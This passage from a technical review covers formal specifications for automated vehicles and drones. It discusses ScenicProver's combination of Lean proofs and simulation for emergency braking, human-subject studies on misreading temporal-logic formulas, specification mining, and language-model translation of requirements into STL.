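Mobileye, which proposed RSS, has the clearest link to formal driving rules. RSS has influenced IEEE 2846, an industry standard on the assumptions that safety models make about other road users. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance to define danger, and writes dangerous situations from an international standard for testing automated cars as STL formulas. Staff at the self-driving company Motional co-wrote the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues, and three people at Toyota's North American research division helped develop the 2026 planner.

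None of these works documents the use of a formula in a car on sale. The formulas for Chinese, Singaporean and German traffic law come from researchers, not from the authorities responsible for the laws. In 2023, Mehdipour and colleagues saw no consensus on how, or how strictly, automated cars should follow such rules.

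## Emergency braking and the combination of proofs, tests and assumptions

The track tests in California covered the whole car, from the laser scanner to the brakes, so the team would have had to repeat them after retraining any of its perception networks.

Checking each part separately would avoid this, but no single method suits every part. A theorem prover can handle a few lines of control code, but not the effect of snow on a sensor. A simulator can include snow, but only in a finite number of runs. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) describes a similar split, with specialised solvers for neural networks and interactive theorem provers for the physical model.

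*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that accepts a different kind of evidence for each part of a system and computes what the combined evidence implies about the whole. The tool describes the environment in Scenic, the language also used to generate the runway scenes for TaxiNet.

### One contract for each part

Their main example is automatic emergency braking. A car follows another and must always stay more than 5 m behind it. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the gap, and a filter passes on the median. The control system turns the median into a throttle or braking command, and the brakes carry it out.

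Each part gets an assume-guarantee contract, which is a pair of formulas in an extension of Linear Temporal Logic. A run satisfies the contract if

```
assumption → guarantee
```

A run in heavy snow therefore satisfies the laser's contract whatever the laser measures, because its assumption is false. These are the contracts and the evidence for them:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
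|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | car ahead at least 1.8 m wide | gap correct within 0.1 m | taken as given |
| Laser | no rain or snow | gap correct within 0.1 m | taken as given |
| Median filter | none | output is the median | proof |
| Perception as a whole | radar's or laser's assumption fails | gap correct within 0.1 m | simulation |
| Speedometer | none | speed is exact | taken as given |
| Safety filter | none | full braking if the measured gap is below a threshold | proof |
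| Brakes | none | full braking cuts speed by 0.9 m/s per time step, or to zero | taken as given, with 99% probability |

The perception system can have a contract because its output is a distance, and a simulator knows the true distance.

The safety filter is a post-posed shield. It overrides the throttle command when the measured gap is too short for the current speed, so a neural network could choose the throttle.

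Together, the contracts have to imply the requirement on the car. The argument is that the measured gap is accurate, so the filter brakes in time, so the car slows down and stays more than 5 m behind. A tool called Pacti combines many of the contracts automatically, but the last step involves arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general, so a person wrote the proof and the proof assistant Lean 4 checked it.

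### Proving some conditions and testing the rest

The median makes a proof possible without any knowledge of the camera. Suppose the true gap is 20 m, the radar measures 20.08 m and the laser 19.93 m. The median is 20.08 m if the camera estimates 35 m, and 19.93 m if it estimates 3 m. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them, so two accurate sensors are enough to keep it accurate.

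This proves the perception contract whenever the car ahead is wide and there is no rain or snow, which is the case in about 35% of the scenes that the Scenic program generates. The simulator only has to cover the rest:

1. Generate a scene and read off the weather and the width of the car ahead.
2. If the proof covers these conditions, count the run as a success without simulating it.
3. Otherwise, simulate the run and check the perception contract.
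4. Compute a lower limit on the probability of success from all the counted runs.

Vin and colleagues call the underlying operation a weak merge. It saves time only if the conditions are known at the start of a run. If the weather could change halfway through, the tool would have to simulate the run to find out whether the proof applied.

In the uncertain conditions, the simulations supported a success probability of at least 93.34%. If the covered share were exactly 35%, the limit for all conditions would be

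```
0.35 · 1 + 0.65 · 0.9334 = 0.957
```

Nobody knows the exact share, so the tool uses the counts from step 4 instead, which give 95.59%.

### Adding up the failures

The perception contract now holds with a probability of at least 95.59%, and the brake contract with at least 99%. Each limit comes with 99.9% confidence, which means that the method behind it produces a correct limit at least 999 times in 1,000. To combine two contracts, ScenicProver uses

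```
P(both hold) ≥ p1 + p2 − 1
```

In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never occur in the same run. Perception then spoils up to 4.41% of runs and the brakes another 1%, which leaves

```
0.9559 + 0.9900 − 1 = 0.9459
```

The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. The remaining contracts count as certain, so they do not lower this figure. The guarantee weakens as the number of uncertain parts grows. For example, ten contracts at 99% each guarantee only 90% together.

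The tool calculates the combined confidence by multiplying 0.999 by 0.999, which gives 99.8%. This calculation assumes that engineers gathered the two pieces of evidence independently. The assumption makes little difference here, because adding the two 0.1% chances of error gives 0.2%, and therefore also 99.8% confidence, without requiring independence.

The sum is valid even if the failures are dependent, provided both probabilities refer to the same distribution of driving conditions. This condition could easily be violated. If the 99% for the brakes came from tests on dry roads, it would not apply to the rainy runs in which the laser is unreliable, and the sum would be meaningless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure and "mismatched validity boundaries".

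### Eight hours of simulation, with and without proofs

Vin and colleagues compared this with testing under all conditions for the same eight hours. A revised version of the paper adds a second example, a drone that must stay more than 1 m from a wall and the floor while inspecting them. Its satellite positioning is accurate to 0.3 m when reception is good, and its position estimates from a camera and motion sensors are equally accurate in moderate wind. Again, a proof covers the conditions in which both guarantees apply.

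| | Braking, tests only | Braking, tests and proofs | Drone, tests only | Drone, tests and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs counted | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs counted by proof | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower limit for the system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the braking example, 15 minutes with proofs gave a better limit than eight hours without them. The drone's limit after four hours with proofs was 99.64%, also better than its limit after eight hours of tests alone.

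The drone proofs saved test time. No run failed, so the limit depends only on how many runs the tool can count, and the proof more than doubled that number. An engineer could reach 99.81% without proofs by running the simulator for about 17 hours, so whether the proofs are worth writing depends on how long they take. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, but Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorems from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so an error by the agent cannot produce a false theorem.

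More simulation would not have closed the gap in the braking example. The perception system succeeded in 93.88% of the runs without proofs. Even if unlimited testing confirmed that figure exactly, the limit for the car would be only 92.88% after subtracting 1% for the brakes. The improvement comes mostly from assuming that the sensor guarantees always hold, which removes failures from 35% of the scenes.

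The braking baseline tests only the perception contract and takes the other parts from the same list of contracts, although Vin and colleagues describe it as a test of the whole car. It counts a run as a failure if the estimated gap is briefly wrong by 20 cm, even if the car stays 30 m behind. A direct test of whether the gap ever falls to 5 m might have given a higher limit than either method. The drone baseline does test the complete requirement.

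### Did the sensor guarantees hold?

The published counts allow a rough check of the most important assumption. The failure rate was 6.1% of runs when tests covered all conditions and 5.4% when they covered only the uncertain ones. If the guaranteed conditions never produced a failure, the first figure should be about two thirds of the second, or 3.6%. The difference between 3.6% and the observed 6.1% is far too large for chance.

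The simplest explanation is that the simulated sensors sometimes failed in conditions where the proof assumes they are accurate. A failure rate of about 7% in those conditions would explain the numbers. The radar model would allow this because its chance of failure rises gradually as the car ahead gets narrower and need not be zero at 1.8 m. The two sets of runs might also have differed in some other way. But if the 7% is right, nearly all of the improvement from 91.55% to 94.59% disappears. The proof would still be valid, just as the stop-sign theorem is when a camera supplies the wrong distance.

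The braking result also assumes that both cars drive at no more than 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h, and that the car ahead never brakes harder than the car behind can. The example contains no neural network. Vin and colleagues model the camera's output as the true distance plus a little random noise, so the example shows how to combine evidence about a learned component but not how to obtain it. They call both examples simplified and leave an industrial one for later.

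### What the assurance case records

ScenicProver lists these assumptions in an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The top entry is the claim about the car, with its probability, confidence and assumptions about speeds and starting positions. The entries below it list each contract with a reference to its Lean proof, the word "Assumed", or the number of simulated runs and failures. Test entries also include a fingerprint of the Scenic program's text, to identify which program generated the scenes.

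This helps when part of the system changes. If the manufacturer fits different brakes, engineers need a new figure for the brake contract and can keep everything else. If they retrain the camera network, the proofs remain valid, but they have to repeat the simulations in uncertain conditions. Those simulations took up all eight hours, so in this example engineers save the least work when they retrain the network.

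The obvious objection is that the method moves the uncertainty into unproved assumptions. The sensor guarantees come from hypothetical manufacturers. The Scenic program sets the share of snowy scenes, and a different share would give a different probability. The simulated tests provide evidence only about the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

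The record addresses this only in part. A reviewer can see that the claim depends on the radar, ask the manufacturer for test data, and replace "certain" with a probability. The fingerprint lets the reviewer confirm which environment program the engineers used, but not whether it resembles real traffic. Someone who reads only the top line sees "94.59% with 99.80% confidence", but the 99.80% accounts only for chance in the tests, not for the possibility that the sensor guarantees are false. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations differ too much in kind to be combined into a single confidence score, and treats finding a sound way to combine them as an open research problem.

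### Mixed evidence in the certification of cars and aircraft

Regulators already accept a mix of evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, auditors check how they manage safety, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars after sale. A meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, quotes Japan's representative as saying that the drafts rely more on a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

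A safety case is an assurance case about safety, so ScenicProver's output would fit naturally into such a system. Assessors weigh the parts of a safety case by judgement, however, whereas ScenicProver calculates a bound. The monitoring requirement also addresses a gap in the braking example, because data from cars in use could reveal that a sensor guarantee is false.

The United States has chosen performance requirements for emergency braking. Under the federal standard FMVSS 127, a car must fully avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026), five times the top speed in the ScenicProver example. The standard was due to apply from September 2029, but in November 2026 the road safety agency NHTSA proposed delaying it by two years. *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (CollisionWeek,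 2026) reports that NHTSA's tests of 2025 models showed difficulties at high speed and in low light.

Real braking systems also brake when they should not. Land Line's *NHTSA* mentions truck drivers' complaints about braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. ScenicProver's contract for the car would not catch this, because a car that never starts moving satisfies it by staying more than 5 m behind. The drone's contract is better here because it also requires progress towards the wall and the floor while they are far away.

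Aviation has long used structured safety arguments, but it has no finished standard for learned components. The joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish one, ED-324, in June 2026. It was still a draft after that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the new target. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, finds uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

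The use of contracts is more mature in conventional aerospace software. A talk announcement in the University of Michigan's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* programme describes how Collins Aerospace combines system-level compositional reasoning with contracts on its code to produce assurance evidence. Engineers can prove a contract for such software from its source code, but for a camera network they would still need tests like those in ScenicProver.

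## Whether people can read and write the specifications correctly

An assurance case is useful to a reviewer only if the reviewer understands its formulas. Researchers often assume that reviewers do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three cited research on human understanding, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment.

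### Does the formula guarantee a win?

Sixty-two adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, read STL formulas that restricted how a blue team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to red players, who never moved. For each of 30 formulas, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the formula wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

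An invented example with simpler rules shows why this is hard. A robot starts at x = 0, y = 4 and must reach x = 8, y = 4 within 30 steps. In each step it can wait or move one square along the grid. A red player at x = 4, y = 1 catches it if it comes within one square. The formula is

```
F[0,30] (x = 8 and y = 4)  and  G[0,12] (y ≥ 3)
```

The first part requires the robot to arrive in time, and the second keeps it out of the red player's reach. A reader who pictures the robot driving straight to the goal in eight steps will probably approve the formula. But the second part expires after step 12. The robot can wait at the start until then, pass directly beside the red player at step 18, and still reach the goal at step 24. That plan satisfies the formula and loses the game. Small changes to the second part change the correct answer:

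| Second part of the formula | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| G[0,30] (y ≥ 3) | every plan wins |
| G[0,12] (y ≥ 3) | some plan loses |
| G[0,30] (y ≥ 5) | no plan satisfies the formula, because the goal is at y = 4 |

On average, participants in the experiment answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%. However, half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so a person who approved every formula without reading it would have averaged 50%.

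Participants tended to approve the formulas. They were usually right about those that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking after finding one winning plan. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the faulty specification gets through.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment also compared specifications shown as a raw formula, as indented English and as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the main problem.

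Siu and colleagues do not claim that real reviewers would also score 45%. The game was new to everyone, a wrong approval cost a participant only a small bonus, and experts rarely check formulas by hand in this way. But the formulas were short compared with what most mobile robots would need.

### Drawing example runs

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people judge formulas better if they work through examples. The 55 participants only had to decide whether a formula guaranteed a win, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One group had to draw runs on the screen before answering: three winning runs to approve a formula, or one losing run to reject it. A second group did the same, but a program rejected any run that did not satisfy the formula. A control group only read the formulas.

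The control group was right 62% of the time, the group that drew runs 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. These differences are not statistically significant, and drawing runs took about twice as long as reading. With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a gain of ten points. An accuracy of 67% is still far too low for approving a safety requirement. The tendency to approve faulty formulas was not clear in this experiment.

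Three winning runs prove only that a formula permits winning. When a formula also allowed a loss, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to give runs that satisfied the formula. They understood the individual rules but did not look for a losing run that also satisfied the formula. One participant did look for one, as a falsification tool would, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

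### Typical mistakes in temporal logic

People also make mistakes when they write formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, gave students and researchers short exercises in LTL about coloured lights or the parts of a toy-like locomotive. All of them had met LTL before. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
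|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In the cruise-control requirement, this would turn the first line below into the second:

```
G[0,4] ( gap < 10  →  F[0,3] gap > 15 )
         gap < 10  →  F[0,3] gap > 15
```

The second formula checks only the gap at the start of the run. If the gaps are 12, 8, 9, 13 and 14 m, the car violates the intended requirement by 1 m but satisfies the second formula with a margin of 2 m, because the gap is not below 10 m at time zero.

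Many people also misread "until". The formula "x until y" requires y to happen at some point, but about half of the 57 students overlooked this when translating into English. Under their reading, a car that brakes forever and never reaches a safe gap would satisfy "keep braking until the gap is safe".

A third mistake caught four of the researchers. The exercise was to write that the red light is on in exactly one state. One of them wrote the first of these formulas, but the second is correct:

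```
F ( red and X G not red )
(not red) U ( red and X G not red )
```

The first formula says only that there is a last red state. The light could have flashed on and off many times before it.

Greenman and colleagues make a slip of this kind in their own study. They describe one wrong answer, "(always red) until not red", as impossible to satisfy, but under the usual definition of "until", it is true whenever the light is off at the start.

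### Can tools, patterns and training help?

Programs can check a controller against a formula, so people don't have to foresee every run at that step. But a program can check whether the formula matches what engineers want only if they have a second precise statement of what they want, and usually the formula is the only one. In the two game experiments, a program could have answered every question, but only because "winning" is easy to define precisely. Greenman and colleagues add that a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way, in which case the tool finds no counterexample and the mistake stays hidden.

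Patterns make specifications easier to write. Researchers have collected common forms of requirement from industrial projects and robot missions, so an engineer can fill in a tested template instead of composing a formula. The engineer still has to choose the right template and numbers.

Better presentation may help with narrower tasks. In a small study in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), people read formulas faster and more accurately when the researchers split them into levels. The study left out participants with low accuracy, however, so its results may not apply to the people who need the most help. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people without training in logic could use an interface to build temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour and understand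 the results. But a person who queries for a behaviour doesn't have to consider every run that a formula permits.

Siu and colleagues cite earlier work on another formal language, Z, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and lawyers, who look for ways to break rules, but none of these studies has tested that approach.

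### Inferring formulas from recorded runs

Specification mining infers formulas from examples, so people don't have to write them by hand. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys the methods for LTL. In the standard version, somebody labels recorded runs as good or bad, and a program looks for the smallest formula that is true of all the good runs and false of all the bad ones.

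The formula has to be small because a program can always fit the data by listing the differences between the recorded runs, and such a list cannot be used to judge new runs. One family of methods uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on until one does. This guarantees the smallest formula but becomes slow on large datasets. Methods based on neural networks handle large, noisy datasets better but may return a formula that does not fit all the examples.

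Suppose that in the good run a car warns its driver and then brakes, and in the bad run it brakes and then warns. A mining tool might return

```
F ( warning and F braking )
```

This specification fits both examples. It also allows a car to brake without warning, then warn, then brake again. The engineer might object to that behavior too, but neither example rules it out.

Bad examples are scarce where safety matters most, as with the insulin pumps. If all the examples are good, the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which allows everything. Neider and Roy describe a method that instead looks for the most specific formula up to a given size, meaning that no other formula within that limit fits the examples and is strictly stronger. However, that formula may forbid harmless behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

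For STL, most methods fix the structure of the formula and infer only parts of it from examples, such as the thresholds in the insulin monitors. Whichever method is used, the person judges the examples instead of the formula. If nobody judges them and the program treats all recorded behaviour as good, the formula describes what the system does, including its faults.

### Translating plain language with language models

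Large language models can now draft formulas from ordinary sentences. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested seven of them on 500 requirements written by experts. The strongest models translated about 89% correctly at the first attempt, and a newer generation did no better. Ye and Yin think part of the problem is missing information. A sentence may leave out a threshold or deadline that its author had in mind, and no translator can recover it from the text.

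Their remedy is to translate each formula back into English and show the result to the user, who either accepts it or explains what is wrong. One requirement said that a projector room's blackout blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The model produced the first formula below:

```
F[0,300] blind_closed
G[0,300] blind_closed
```

In the back-translation, the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user replied that it must stay closed throughout, and the model produced the second formula without the user having to read either one.

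| Model | Correct at first attempt | Correct after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models | about 89% | 98.0–99.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 17.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6.8% | 7.8% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the feedback was only an instruction to try again, so the content of the corrections mattered. The smallest model could not use the corrections.

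An accuracy of 99% per formula is not enough for a large set of rules. At that accuracy, a model translating the 57 Chinese traffic rules that Sun and colleagues formalised would have a 44% chance of getting at least one formula wrong, assuming its errors were independent.

The result need not conflict with that of Siu and colleagues, whose participants did no better with English text than with formulas. Those participants had to work out everything that a set of rules allowed, whereas Ye and Yin's users compare a sentence with what they meant. Back-translation exposes a wrong operator, but it would help less with the grid example above. There, "stay at y ≥ 3 for the first 12 steps and reach the goal within 30" is an accurate translation, and a reader could accept it without thinking of the robot that waits.

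Vague requirements are harder to translate. *ClarifySTL* (2026) asks the user questions before translating. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, it reports accuracies of 58–68% on requirements with various kinds of vagueness or ambiguity from one dataset. The user's answers can supply a missing deadline, but this method cannot catch a mistranslation of a clear requirement, so it complements back-translation.

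Units and arithmetic are another source of error. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, built a benchmark of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, 73% of which need some calculation. For example, "above 10,000 ft at 200 knots or more within half an hour" becomes

```
F[0,1800] ( altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89 )
```

in seconds, metres and metres per second. A model that copies 10,000 into the formula has the structure right but demands more than three times the altitude. Ye and colleagues therefore report two scores, one for structure alone and one that also checks the numbers, and let the model hand its calculations to ordinary programs.

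### Catching a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing

A parser accepts all of the faulty formulas above, since their syntax is correct. Different mistakes need different checks:

| Mistake | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | the robot must reach y = 4 and stay at y ≥ 5 | a solver finds that no run satisfies the formula |
| Rule that never applies | a rule for gaps below 10 m, tested on cars that never get that close | a vacuity check reports that the formula was true only because its condition never arose |
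| Wrong operator | "eventually closed" for "always closed" | translation back into English |
| Wrong unit | feet treated as metres | automatic unit conversion |
| Missing requirement | a following rule with no minimum gap | runs that satisfy the formula but look wrong to a person |

Some of these checks are automatic. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translates formulas back into English and has a language model score how well the result matches the original sentence in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. A low score suggests that the translation may be wrong, but the check can't detect an original sentence that misstates what its author wanted. For people who must judge the formula themselves, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers timeline pictures and explanations that link each part of the requirement to part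 of the formula.

A missing requirement is the hardest error to find because it doesn't make the formula inconsistent. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program generate varied runs that barely satisfy the formula and show them to the reviewer. People would then not have to do the search themselves, which most of them did badly. However, the worst behaviour does not always have the narrowest margin, as the tailgating cruise control showed. The program should therefore also search for runs that are extreme in other ways, such as those with the smallest gap or the hardest braking.

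### The specification bottleneck

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, puts the "specification bottleneck" first among four challenges for the field. Proofs, tests and monitors need a precise requirement, but the requirements for a real system are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, accident reports and the unspoken expectations of experts.

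Under the agenda, language models propose requirements and formulas, which independent tools then check and send back for repair. In TARGET, one system it describes, a model translates traffic rules into a small structured language, and a program checks the result and builds simulated driving tests from it. The model therefore doesn't have to be trusted, as long as the checker catches its mistakes.

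This division of labour works well when a precise, correct answer already exists. For instance, a tool can check whether a translated program behaves like the original. The first formula for a requirement has no precise original to check it against, and the agenda acknowledges that a valid formula can still misrepresent the requirement or omit an important exception. The agenda therefore includes human review among the checks, but the game experiments suggest that human review is the weakest of them unless reviewers get better tools than the formula itself.

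The agenda's long-term goal is a "living assurance specification", a shared collection of requirements and assumptions that engineers update as they learn from tests and operation. Each regulation would link to the formula that expresses it, the tests and proofs that use the formula, and the monitor that enforces it. The agenda leaves open how to resolve conflicts between requirements from different sources.

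When tests, proofs and monitors all use one formula, they also share its errors. If an engineer leaves out "always", the tests will pass, the proof will succeed and the monitor will raise no alarm, because all three check the same wrong formula. Once somebody notices the mistake, the links would at least let the engineer find every test, proof and monitor that needs redoing.
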